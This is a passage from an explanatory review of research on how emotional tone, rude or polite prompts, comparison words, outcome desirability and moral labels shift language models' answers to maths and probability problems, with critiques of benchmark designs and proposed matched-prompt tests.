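A smaller control in *TEMPER* is more convincing because it thoroughly rewrote problems in other unusual styles. *TEMPER* rewrote all 900 problems in mock-Shakespearean, bureaucratic and "gross but neutral" styles, the last of which described decay and grime in a flat voice, without emotional words. It then tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the versions that kept the mathematics intact.

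The archaic and bureaucratic versions didn't lower scores, so an odd style alone doesn't explain the result, at least for these two small models. The gross versions lowered scores by about 3.5 points, slightly more than the emotional ones did. The drop may come from vivid, unpleasant content rather than an emotional tone. Calling a character "bad" adds a judgement but very little vivid detail, so even a firm result here would be weak evidence about moral labels.

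Raising the setting that controlled emotional intensity also increased the average loss for four small models from 2.8 points to 17.5, even after the researchers removed the rewrites they judged faulty. But the share of faulty rewrites also rose, from about 1% to 39%. If the filter missed the same share of faulty rewrites at every setting, many more would have remained at the higher ones, so damaged problems may explain some of the extra loss.

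### Why recovery doesn't settle the matter

Dokme and colleagues also attribute the loss to emotional style, citing the 70% recovery rate. A translator that saw only the emotional version couldn't have restored information that the rewrite had destroyed.

But a high recovery rate would be likely even if emotion had no effect. Suppose that any new wording makes a model fail a random 10% of the problems it can normally solve. If 100 such problems were rewritten emotionally, the model would fail ten. Neutral rewrites of those ten are also new wordings, so the model would fail about one and solve the other nine. The recovery rate would be 90%, even though rewording alone caused every failure.

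This happens because the calculation starts with cases that went wrong and omits those that went right by chance. The 18 models gave 97,200 answers to the emotional versions. The average losses imply a net fall of about 3,600 correct answers, so if 6,388 answers went from right to wrong, about 2,800 must have gone from wrong to right. A fairer test would also take the cases that went wrong after an *unemotional* paraphrase, rewrite them again, and compare the two recovery rates.

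Average accuracy doesn't have this selection problem. On GSM8K, neutral rewriting recovered 3.9 of the 5.1 points the open-source models had lost, about three quarters. The frontier models recovered 0.8 of 2.3 points, about a third, and GPT-5.4 recovered nothing. Most of the frontier models' loss remained after the emotional wording was removed, which suggests that the emotional rewrites had made some problems less clear.

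One of Dokme and colleagues' examples shows how this can happen. Emily scores 16 points in the first round of a game and 33 in the second, then loses 48, which leaves her with 1. In the sad version, her 16 points are followed by "a brief surge to 33 points", which could mean that she scored 33 more points or that her total rose to 33. On the second reading, she finishes with −15. The neutralised version states that she scored 33 points in the second round. A model that fails the sad version but solves the neutral one may do so because the neutral sentence is clearer.

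In another example, the original problem has a drill with "7 rows each for 5 different Schools" and 8 children in each row. The emotional version, as shortened in the paper, has 7 rows "divided among 5 different Schools". The intended answer is 280, but 56 is a sensible answer to the new wording.

Dokme and colleagues used two language models to screen the 2,400 GSM8K rewrites for such errors. Three rewrites remained suspect, but the researchers judged all three borderline and confirmed no errors. However, people reviewed only the cases that the models had flagged. People also missed an error in a separate sample, where crowdworkers approved a sad rewrite in which five boxes of 50 marbles had become empty. Claude Haiku caught that error.

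Neutral rewriting can also make a problem easier than the original, and removing emotion can't explain that improvement because the original had no emotional wording. On MultiArith, the open-source models averaged 86.6% on the originals and 87.8% on the neutralised versions. Mistral 7B improved from 52.0% to 61.3%.

Emotional or unpleasant rewriting probably hurts small models' performance more than rewording alone does. Performance dropped only slightly for the strongest models tested, and unclear rewrites could account for much of that drop.

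### The pull of "more", "less" and "equal"

Unemotional words can affect arithmetic too. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) built a benchmark called MathComp from 300 pairs of short word problems. Each pair gives enough information to calculate a total for Person A and another for Person B, such as the hours they spend cleaning. The model must answer whether B's total is "more" than A's, "less" or "equal". Some versions add a question such as "Did Person A spend more...", and others add a remark that Person A often spends more.

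The researchers measured the direction of errors as well as their number. For the answer "more", they divided the number of times a model wrongly chose it by the number of problems where it was wrong. "More" is correct in 87 of the 300 problems and wrong in the other 213. With a neutral question at the start, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly chose "more" in 56 of those 213 problems, or 26%.

When the models gave one-word answers, putting "more", "less" or "equal" in the prompt generally made them more likely to choose that word. They rarely chose "equal" by mistake after a neutral question, but the error rate reached 94% in one case when the prompt contained "equal". Letting the models reason freely before answering brought most error rates below 30%.

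Some of these errors may come from confusion about which person the answer describes. The correct answer describes Person B, while the added sentence is about Person A. If A often spends less, a model that relies on this remark would conclude that B spends more. Sonnet's errors fit this pattern. It wrongly answered "more" in 51% to 58% of cases after a remark containing "less", but in only 25% to 28% after one containing "more". In one answer format, models also often solved the problem correctly but then described the result for A instead of B, using the word in the prompt.

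In another MathComp test, which resembles changing a character label, Shafiei and colleagues replaced "Person A" with "a person" and "Person B" with a description such as "a woman". When a direct question containing "more" came first, Sonnet's wrong "more" answers rose from 43 to 98 out of 213 with "a woman" and to 95 with "a man", so gender can't explain most of the increase. The loss of the clear labels "A" and "B" might explain it. With a neutral question at the end, both descriptions lowered the error rate. A tester who replaces "the customer" with "the thief" could see similar shifts for reasons unrelated to morality.

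The six models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and the problems are comparisons of totals, not of probabilities.

### Rude and polite prompts

Tone can also be directed at the model. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions with openings that ranged from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "Hey gofer, figure this out." Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness. When they repeated the test in February 2026, accuracy no longer rose steadily (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026).

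| Tone | GPT-4o in 2025 | GPT-4o in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The original gap of 4 points is two questions out of 50. Its p-values came from comparing ten runs on the same questions, so they don't show that rudeness would help on other questions. One of the questions that Dobariya and Kumar print is about probability. The task is to find the chance that a child will show a recessive trait if both parents carry one copy of the gene, which is 25%. They give no separate result for this question.

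In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) used some of the same openings with three other models and 1,446 questions, none of them on mathematics. Accuracy was generally higher with neutral or very polite openings than with very rude ones. The differences were statistically significant only in some humanities subjects, and mostly lost significance when the researchers pooled the subjects.

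The second Penn State paper also tested four models on 570 questions from 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats to the list of tones. Accuracy varied by about 2 percentage points or less for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It fell from 82.4% with no opening to 71.2% after threats for GPT-5-nano, and from 70.9% to 60.5% after flattery for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Those large falls didn't recur when the researchers retested the same models on the same questions in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026). GPT-5-nano scored 86.4% after a neutral opening and 86.9% after a threat. Flash Lite scored 88.3% after a neutral opening and 86.8% after flattery. This time the researchers told the models to reason step by step, which may have prevented the falls, but they also changed the openings.

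None of these are leading models today. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in November 2026 that GPT-4o was no longer available to most users (*Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, *Fortune*).

#### The effect on computing cost

In Kumar and Dobariya's test, tone changed the length of answers far more than their accuracy. Accuracy varied by less than 3 points for every model, but Flash Lite averaged 1,222 tokens after the neutral opening and 2,195 after the polite one, an increase of 80%. Kumar and Dobariya give the difference as 44.3% because they measure it against the longer answer. Providers usually charge by the token, so longer answers cost more.

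Kumar told *Fortune* that rude and threatening language produces shorter answers, while polite and flattering language produces longer ones. GPT-4o fits this description, averaging 223 tokens after the rude opening and 291 after flattery. The Gemini models fit it less well, since Flash Lite wrote more after the rude opening than after the neutral one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its longest answers after threats.

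The openings also differed in their instructions. The rude one included "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", the neutral one requested a single letter, and the polite one told the model to evaluate the question carefully. A model that followed these instructions would write less after the rude and neutral openings and more after the polite one, even if tone had no effect on it.

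## Whether models judge bad outcomes less likely

In the Hercules problem, calling the dog "bad" criticises him and is also unwelcome news for his owner. If a model avoids the word because the news is unwelcome, which would be desirability bias, it should also underestimate the probability of hurricanes, lost matches and failed exams, which involve no wrongdoing. Psychologists have looked for this bias in people since the 1950s and have found it much more reliably in predictions than in stated probabilities.

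### The marked-card experiments

*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews the research on people. In the classic experiment, from 1951, the psychologist Marks showed children five pairs of card packs. Both packs in a pair had the same share of picture cards (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%). Drawing a picture card from one pack won a point, and drawing one from the other lost a point. Marks told the children the proportions and asked before each draw whether they really expected a picture.

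Wishing can't change which card comes up, so the children should have given the same answers for both packs. But when only 10% of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected a picture if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a smaller effect. Across all proportions of marked cards, 61% expected a marked card when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

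Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples of adults who made predictions like these. The odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it, so if 40% of people would predict an unwanted card, about 60% would predict a wanted one. In nine samples where people instead judged how likely the outcome was, the average effect was 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.10 to 0.12). About half of these studies found a small pessimistic effect. Outside games of chance, five samples showed a small effect of 0.20 standard deviations.

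People can therefore know that the chance is 50% and still answer "marked". When half of the cards are marked, both predictions are equally likely to be right, so people can choose the one they prefer without losing accuracy. The effect on predictions did tend to be largest at 50%, although the differences between proportions weren't statistically significant. The dog problem also asks for a choice between two options, so a tester who wants to know how likely a model rates each option about Hercules should ask for probabilities as well.

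In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) tried hard to find a bias in stated probabilities. In four experiments, people looked at a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and estimated the chance of drawing one colour. Their estimates were no higher when that colour won them money than when it lost them money.

Two further experiments used short stories about rivals, such as firms competing for a contract. Some details made one rival more appealing without affecting its chances, which is close to what a moral label does in a probability problem. Readers did not think the appealing rival was more likely to win. Bar-Hillel and Budescu found slight evidence of bias only when readers stood to win a prize themselves. In a last experiment, some people would earn money from a large weekly change in the Dow Jones share index and others from a small one. The first group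 did not judge a large change more likely than the second group did.

Given these results, a model that learned to imitate people's probability estimates might show hardly any desirability bias in games of chance.

### Urns, hurricanes and football

In *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3. Their scenarios involved drawing a ball from an urn, a hurricane, a football match, and a match of quidditch, the sport in Harry Potter. Each prompt included a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, described as the average of 100 or 10,000 simulated trials. The model then estimated the chance of the outcome.

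The outcome had five levels, from highly undesirable to highly desirable. Prompts gave the model no role, asked it to imagine itself in the situation, or had it play a named character, such as Taylor, a 45-year-old professional living in Florida. Yongsatianchot and Marsella ran each of the 360 combinations ten times per model.

For the urn and the hurricane, no model showed a clear pattern of wishful thinking. With the urn, models often stressed objectivity and calculated the probability explicitly. The clearest effects appeared in sport, when the model played a character and the stated probability was 50%:

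| Model and sport | Highly undesirable outcome | Highly desirable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, football | 40.0% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek V3, quidditch | 33.0% | 62.5% |

With a neutral outcome or no role, the estimates stayed at 50%. The number of simulated trials made no difference, although a figure based on 10,000 trials is more reliable than one based on 100 and so gives less reason to hope that the true probability is more favorable.

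One of DeepSeek's other results looks more like confusion than wishful thinking. When the stated chance of a highly undesirable quidditch result was 75%, its average answer was 26%. Wishful thinking could have lowered the estimate, but the 49-point drop is far larger than any other in the experiment, and 26% is almost exactly the 25% chance that the result would not happen. DeepSeek may have given the probability for the wrong side in most of its runs, much as the models in the MathComp test sometimes described Person A when the question was about Person B.

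Sports fans overestimate their team's chances, so even a clear effect, such as a model answering 66.5% while playing a fan, may be accurate role-play rather than a miscalculation. Yongsatianchot and Marsella consider the absence of wishful thinking a shortcoming because they want models that can simulate people, but someone testing whether a model calculates correctly would consider it a strength. The sports results also come from only one football scenario and one quidditch scenario.

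#### Telling the model to feel hopeful

A second experiment used only the urn and stated a probability of 50%, based on just ten simulated trials. Yongsatianchot and Marsella tested six more models, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 3. Some prompts told the model to consider human biases and to let the character's emotions guide its actions where appropriate. Others added, "You feel really hopeful about the outcome."

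With this encouragement, three models gave clearly higher estimates for desirable outcomes than for undesirable ones. Claude Opus 3 averaged 65.7% versus 35.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.5% versus 38.5%, and Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking 52.5% versus 45.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 3 and GPT-4.5 also gave estimates above 50% when the character had nothing to gain or lose, and wrote about feeling optimistic.

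Emotional wording can therefore change a model's answer even to a simple urn problem. However, besides mentioning hope, the prompt gave the model a character to play and invited it to reason with that character's biases. The models are also from early 2025, and the result doesn't show what a current model would do with a hopeful character and no such invitation.

### Asking about success and failure separately

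Real forecasting questions don't come with a stated probability, so a tester can't compare the model's estimate with a correct answer. *OptimismBench* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by using two prompts for each event. In one of its 60 scenarios, a student has attended most classes and revised for a final exam, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. The model estimates the probability that the student passes in response to one prompt, and the probability that the student does not pass in response to a separate one. The two estimates should add up to 100%.

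The bias score, called Skew, is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

and the benchmark counts a positive score as optimism. In one run, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. Its score for the pair was 72 − (100 − 20) = −8, which counts as pessimism. Averaged over all the scenarios, 14 of 16 models scored as optimistic and two as pessimistic:

| Model | Skew | Model | Skew |
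|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 | Mistral Small | +9.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +13.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 | Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | +11.2 | GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.3 | Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

#### What the score measures

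Rearranging the formula gives Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two probabilities leaves the score unchanged. A model that gives success 80% and failure 30% scores +10, and so does a more pessimistic model that gives success 30% and failure 80%.

A little algebra shows what has gone wrong. Let p be the estimate that a model would give without any bias. Suppose that it adds *a* points to whatever outcome the question mentions, and that optimism adds another *o* points to successes and takes *o* points from failures. Then:

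- P(success) = p + a + o
- P(failure) = (100 − p) + a − o
- Skew = 2a

Skew measures the habit of giving high probabilities to any outcome, good or bad, so optimism cancels out. Krizan and Windschitl warn about this habit in research on people, because a researcher who asks only about desired events can mistake it for optimism.

For six of the models, *OptimismBench* also reports average answers for success and failure separately, from a smaller set of runs:

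| Model | Average for success | Average for failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

Four of the six models gave failure a higher average probability than success, yet the paper labels three of those four "optimistic". It notes that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both outcomes, which it calls joint inflation, but still labels that model "optimistic". The averages don't prove that the models are pessimistic either, because the scenarios have no known answers. Perhaps most shops that start selling online, or most people who take up an exercise routine, really do fail.

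The benchmark does establish that the probabilities models give for complementary events often don't add up to 1. To detect desirability bias, a tester could copy Marks's design and keep the event fixed while changing who wants it. For instance, two prompts could include the same weather records and ask for the chance of rain tomorrow. In one, a farmer hopes for rain, and in the other, a couple are getting married outdoors. A habit of giving high numbers would affect both estimates equally, so any consistent difference between them would have to come from the wish.

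#### Problems that include the number

*OptimismBench* also has 15 control questions with a known probability. Some state the rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate for graduate admissions, and others need a line of arithmetic, such as the chance that a fair die lands above 4. Every model gave the correct value, whether the question was about the good outcome or the bad one. This agrees with the urn results and is more direct evidence about probability puzzles than the Skew scores. But the questions are very easy, so these results can't rule out a bias in problems that take several steps.

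Models made few conjunction errors on the benchmark, but they broke another rule of probability more often. When evidence for an outcome grows step by step, a model's estimate should keep moving in one direction. In English, the estimates of the five models tested on both rules moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases. So a model that reliably solves the dog problem might still mishandle the cheat's coin, where it has to revise a probability as the heads accumulate.

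Changing one added sentence in a scenario from encouraging to discouraging shifted estimates by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet 4.6. These sentences contain evidence, such as a student's correct answers to practice questions, so they aren't framing in the sense used here.

### When a choice changes but the arithmetic doesn't

Good and bad outcomes can also affect what a model chooses to do. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without its thinking mode, a set of decisions that each had three options:

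- a certain 0.5 points
- a 50% chance of 1 point, otherwise nothing
- a 25% chance of 2 points, otherwise nothing

Every option here has an expected value (its payoff multiplied by its probability) of 0.5. Payne put these numbers into stories about sport, business, careers and international crises. One version of each story presented the points as gains, and the other as losses prevented. The table shows how often the models chose the certain option.

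| Story | Presented as gains | Presented as preventing losses |
|---|---|---|
| Championship match | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

Losses made the models take much more risk in the match scenario but less risk in the career scenario. Jev's returned probabilities had also shifted in opposite directions between scenarios.

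The options in these problems have the same expected value, so preferring the safe or the risky one is a matter of taste rather than an arithmetic error. Payne estimates that o3 calculated the expected values correctly in about 85% of its military decisions. In one example, it found that all three options had an expected value of 0.5 and chose to deploy forces because this offered a credible deterrent. In another, it found the same three values and chose to negotiate. In the dog problem, however, one option is more probable than the other, so a model that picks the less probable one has given a wrong answer.

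Some of the shifts may be sensible, because the two versions of the match differ in more than wording. In the "gains" version the score is level, but in the "losses" version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach who cares only about winning would not benefit from a guaranteed half-point when trailing by 15.

#### Removing the story

Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 a purely symbolic version of the decision, and the effect of gains and losses disappeared. Each model answered 200 times. o3 called the options equivalent every time, and GPT-4o did so 196 times. When the models had to pick one, they chose the certain option in all 399 valid answers, for both gains and losses.

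Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the stories. The symbolic version did produce very different results, but it seems to have added a rule as well as removing the language. According to o3's written reasoning, the problem defined the value of an outcome as equal to its points, so the three options were tied by definition. The stories had no such rule, so answers could also take deterrence or pride into account. A fairer comparison would add the rule to the stories too, for example by telling the coach to maximise expected points and report any tie.

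### Stated probabilities and the way a story continues

Yongsatianchot and Marsella recommend checking whether a model's stated estimates agree with the probabilities it assigns to individual tokens. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues made this kind of comparison on ten models whose internal probabilities researchers can access. They asked the models multiple-choice questions about dice, coins and illnesses. They also rewrote each question as an unfinished text, such as "The sum of their faces is equal to", and measured the probability of each possible next word.

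In one example, Llama 3.3 70B read some statistics about hospital workers. Of those in surgical wards, who make up 18% of the staff, 8% have burnout and 13% have anxiety. Among the others, the figures are 16% and 10%. For a worker called Sam, whose ward is unknown, the probabilities are:

- burnout: 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.56%
- anxiety: 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% = 10.54%

When asked for the probability that Sam has anxiety, Llama assigned a 99.96% probability to the correct option, 11%. But when it had to complete a reply naming Sam's most likely condition, it assigned a 99.08% probability to "anxiety", although burnout is more likely. It then calculated the probabilities of both conditions correctly but still gave anxiety as the more likely one.

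Completing the unfinished reply is harder than answering the multiple-choice question because it requires comparing several weighted averages instead of calculating one, and because Llama had to name the condition before writing any calculation. This may explain part of the difference in Sam's case, but simpler problems showed a difference too. When a text about coin flips mentioned the result of an earlier flip, the models answered most multiple-choice questions correctly but often gave the highest probability to the wrong continuation.

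Mentioning an irrelevant event distorted the models' continuations. Llama gave the six faces of a fair die nearly equal probabilities on a first roll. An earlier roll doesn't affect the next one, but when the text mentioned that the die had already landed on a particular number, Llama's probabilities for the next roll became much less even, with that number too likely or too unlikely. The other models showed similar patterns.

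Mondal and colleagues suggest that these continuation probabilities can be read as a model's beliefs, but this is debatable. A model trained on human writing may have learned how stories about dice usually go rather than how dice behave, just as a novelist can make a coin land heads at the crucial moment without believing that the coin is biased. The probabilities still determine what the model writes, so a mistake like the one about Sam can mislead a reader even if the probabilities don't reflect beliefs.

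All of these outcomes are neutral, so the experiment doesn't measure desirability bias, but it suggests looking for the bias in the text a model writes. A model that correctly states a 1/6 chance of rolling a six may write far fewer sixes when a six means Alice has to give up her dogs. A tester could compare this with how often the model writes a six when it means she has to change the dogs' feeding time.

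### Skin cream and gun control

Wishes can also affect how people read data. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave people a small table of results and changed only what it was about. The neutral version showed how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream, while the political version showed data from a study of a gun ban.

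The table is designed to mislead anyone who compares raw counts. These invented figures work the same way:

| | Better | Worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 80 | 71% |
| Did not use it | 100 | 20 | 83% |

More people got better with the cream than without it, but only because more people used it. A smaller share of users than non-users improved, so the data were evidence against the cream. People with strong numerical skills were much better at noticing this when the data were about a rash. When the data were about gun control, answers divided along political lines and became less accurate. Skilled liberals, for example, tended to read the data correctly only when the data suggested that gun control works. The people with the strongest numerical skills seemed the most prone to this bias.

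That last finding is disputed. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* used the same approach and found motivated reasoning, but not the special effect of numerical skill. In emails published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that the newer study had a different design and that its sample differed in size and in its range of numerical skill and political views.

The table has two advantages over the dog problem for testing a language model, because every number stays fixed while the labels change and the tester can swap the rows to make the data favour either side. A moral version could compare dogs trained kindly with dogs trained cruelly. If a model read the table correctly when the data favoured kind training but incorrectly when they favoured cruel training, its answers would be biased towards the morally preferable conclusion. The question would have to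 be about what the table shows, because a model asked whether cruel training works could reasonably draw on other knowledge.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested ten models on four other political studies without giving the models a political identity. The prompts described policies such as an energy law or drilling for oil, and varied cues that push people towards their party's view or towards an accurate judgement. The models' support for the policies did not closely follow the human pattern. The highest correlation in any study was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini, where 1 means the same ranking of conditions and 0 means no relation. Some correlations were negative.

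A low correlation shows that the models didn't react as people did, but they may still have been biased in some other way. Support for a policy also has no correct value, so these results can't show whether models misread data. Many models dropped out of the comparisons because they gave too few usable answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped out of all four. Pate and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models behaved more like motivated reasoners after receiving a persona, such as a political affiliation. Like Sonnet's optimism about football, this kind of bias seems to depend heavily on the role the model is given.

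## Finding the cause when an answer changes

A tester who has run the matched versions often enough to be confident that a model fails the "bad dog" version more often than the "deaf dog" version still doesn't know why. The model may be recalling a puzzle from its training text, choosing whichever option fits the story, or interpreting the options differently from the person who wrote the answer key. It may have been trained to avoid harsh judgements, or the moral word may disrupt how it processes the rest of the problem.

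Each explanation leads to predictions that a test could show to be false. Testers have to rely on these predictions because hardly any existing evidence involves moral labels.

### Recalling a familiar problem

The Linda and Monty Hall problems appear in many textbooks and web pages, so a model can learn their answers along with their wording. When given a similar problem, it may repeat the learned answer without working it out. Changing a word can then cause an error because the model no longer produces the learned answer, or because it still does when the change has made that answer wrong.

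In *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024), Jiang and colleagues altered well-known conjunction and logic problems by changing names, mentioning celebrities, adding irrelevant material and replacing words such as "all" with synonyms, and found evidence of token bias. The models they tested are now old, but Avena and colleagues have a similar doubt about newer ones, which no longer made the usual errors on classic psychological tests. This could mean that the newer models reason better or that they recognise the tests.

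#### The golden sheep

The altered Monty Hall problem helps separate these possibilities, because a model that relies on recognition will get it wrong. Two doors hide sheep and the third hides a car. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to get it back, so the contestant wants this "golden sheep" and not the car. The host knows where the car is but can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host chooses at random among the other doors that hide a sheep and opens one, revealing the ordinary sheep.

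| Behind the contestant's door | Starting probability | Chance that the host shows the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1/2, so the chance that the contestant already has the golden sheep is (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3, and it is better not to switch.

Several models answered "switch", which would be good advice for someone who wanted the car, since the other closed door hides it two times in three. These models may have given the textbook answer and overlooked the change of prize. A wrong choice among three options could also be an ordinary slip, so a tester should read the model's reasoning. An argument about winning the car would suggest that the model recalled the textbook answer.

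#### Puzzles made easy

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* applies the same idea to 97 well-known puzzles. The researchers edited each one slightly to make the answer obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles".

In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, although proving this takes some thought. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all end up maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it reworked the proof for the original puzzle and never mentioned the simple pairing.

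For 64 of the unpuzzles, the researchers also made a version with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch clubs when they meet. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models tested.

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
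| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better in the new setting. If they had been unable to do the reasoning, changing chameleons into football fans shouldn't have helped. Language models drafted the new versions and people checked them, so clearer wording may explain part of the improvement. o3 improved by only about three problems, which suggests that recall causes less trouble in stronger models.

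Recall could explain why a model fails both versions of the dog problem, but it doesn't easily explain a gap between them, because neither "bad" nor "deaf" appears in the Linda problem. A tester could check whether recall causes the gap by comparing the two words again in conjunction problems that don't resemble any famous puzzle. If the gap stays the same size, recall is probably not the cause.

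### Following associations between words

By learning to predict text, a language model learns which words tend to appear together. In "The Dogs of Alice", "well-groomed" suits the household and has already appeared in the description of Minosse as "very large and well-groomed". A model that chose the option that best continued the story would therefore choose the longer one, which includes "well-groomed".

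*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2024) found that models' accuracy depends heavily on how likely the task, the input and the answer are to appear in training text. A correct answer is therefore harder for a model to produce when it is unlikely text, such as "Hercules is a bad dog" after a paragraph about delightful dogs.

Shaw and colleagues cite more recent work on "leakage", in which irrelevant details of a prompt influence the content of the response. Gonen and colleagues (2025) ask in their title whether liking yellow implies driving a school bus. Köprü and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect for emotional tone, strongest for negative text. An unpleasant word in a probability problem might leak into the answer in the same way, but these studies didn't test that.

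#### Human-like errors in 38 models

If models pick up human associations from human writing, they might also make human errors. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, gave 38 models 383 logic problems. A psychological theory predicted the particular mistake that people would make on each one. In one example, an alchemist has found that:

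- either cosmic dust can transmute things and vital mercury can bend time, or cosmic dust can grant immortality and vital mercury can affect spirits
- cosmic dust can grant immortality

It doesn't follow that vital mercury can affect spirits, because the first alternative could be true and cosmic dust could grant immortality as well.

The models gave logically correct answers 40.6% of the time on average, and the stronger ones were no more accurate. But when stronger models were wrong, they were more likely to make the predicted human mistake. The correlation between this tendency and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was a moderate 0.36, so there were many exceptions. Reversing the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference, significantly reduced these mistakes in 27 of the 38 models.

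The study gives only indirect support to the idea that word associations cause errors. Richardson and colleagues chose strange subjects such as alchemy to limit the influence of familiar content, so the errors probably came from the structure of the problems. Other researchers have found errors that don't look human. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), for example, found models that reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer.

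A tester can check for association in the dog problem by calling Minosse "long-legged" instead of "well-groomed" without changing the options. If association causes the errors, the model should make fewer of them. The tester can also replace "well-groomed" in the longer option with a trait that nothing in the story suggests, such as "born on a Tuesday". If the model chooses the longer option just as often, the second trait's fit with the story isn't the reason. The word-replacement study, which used codes such as "b321", can't distinguish association from recall because the codes made the problem both less suggestive and less familiar.

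### Reading the question as conversation

When someone says "some of the guests left", most listeners infer that others stayed, although the sentence doesn't rule out that everyone left. Linguists call this kind of inference a *conversational implicature*. Similarly, "a bad dog" next to "a bad but well-groomed dog" can suggest a dog that is *not* well-groomed, so choosing the longer option is defensible.

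Early models were poor at such inferences. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) gives an example in which a user asks, "Have you seen my phone?" and GPT-3 replies, "Yes, I have seen your phone." The study found that neither large-scale training on text nor further training on conversations had been enough to teach models this skill. Today's chatbots are much better at conversation, so they may be more likely to read "bad" as "bad and unkempt". No published study seems to have tested whether they do, but if they do, making a model better at conversation could lower its score on the dog problem.

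One possible test is to rewrite the shorter option as "a bad dog, whether or not he is well-groomed". But this puts "well-groomed" into both options, so a model that follows associations might improve too. A better test states the share of bad dogs that are well groomed and varies it. Take 1,000 dogs, of which 50 are bad:

| Share of bad dogs that are well groomed | Bad | Bad and well-groomed | Bad and unkempt |
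|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |

A model that reads "bad" literally should always choose that option, because 50 is the largest number in every row. A model that reads "bad" as "bad and unkempt" should choose the shorter option at 20% and 40%, and the longer one at 60% and 80%. If a model's choices don't switch at about one half, the second reading is probably not the cause.

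#### Disputing the story

A model may also dispute the question rather than answer it. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) examines how five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, handle arithmetic problems that make no sense. The models declined to answer in about a third of cases. But o3 calculated an answer to 29% of these problems as if nothing were wrong, and the models mostly didn't comment on problems that were merely unrealistic.

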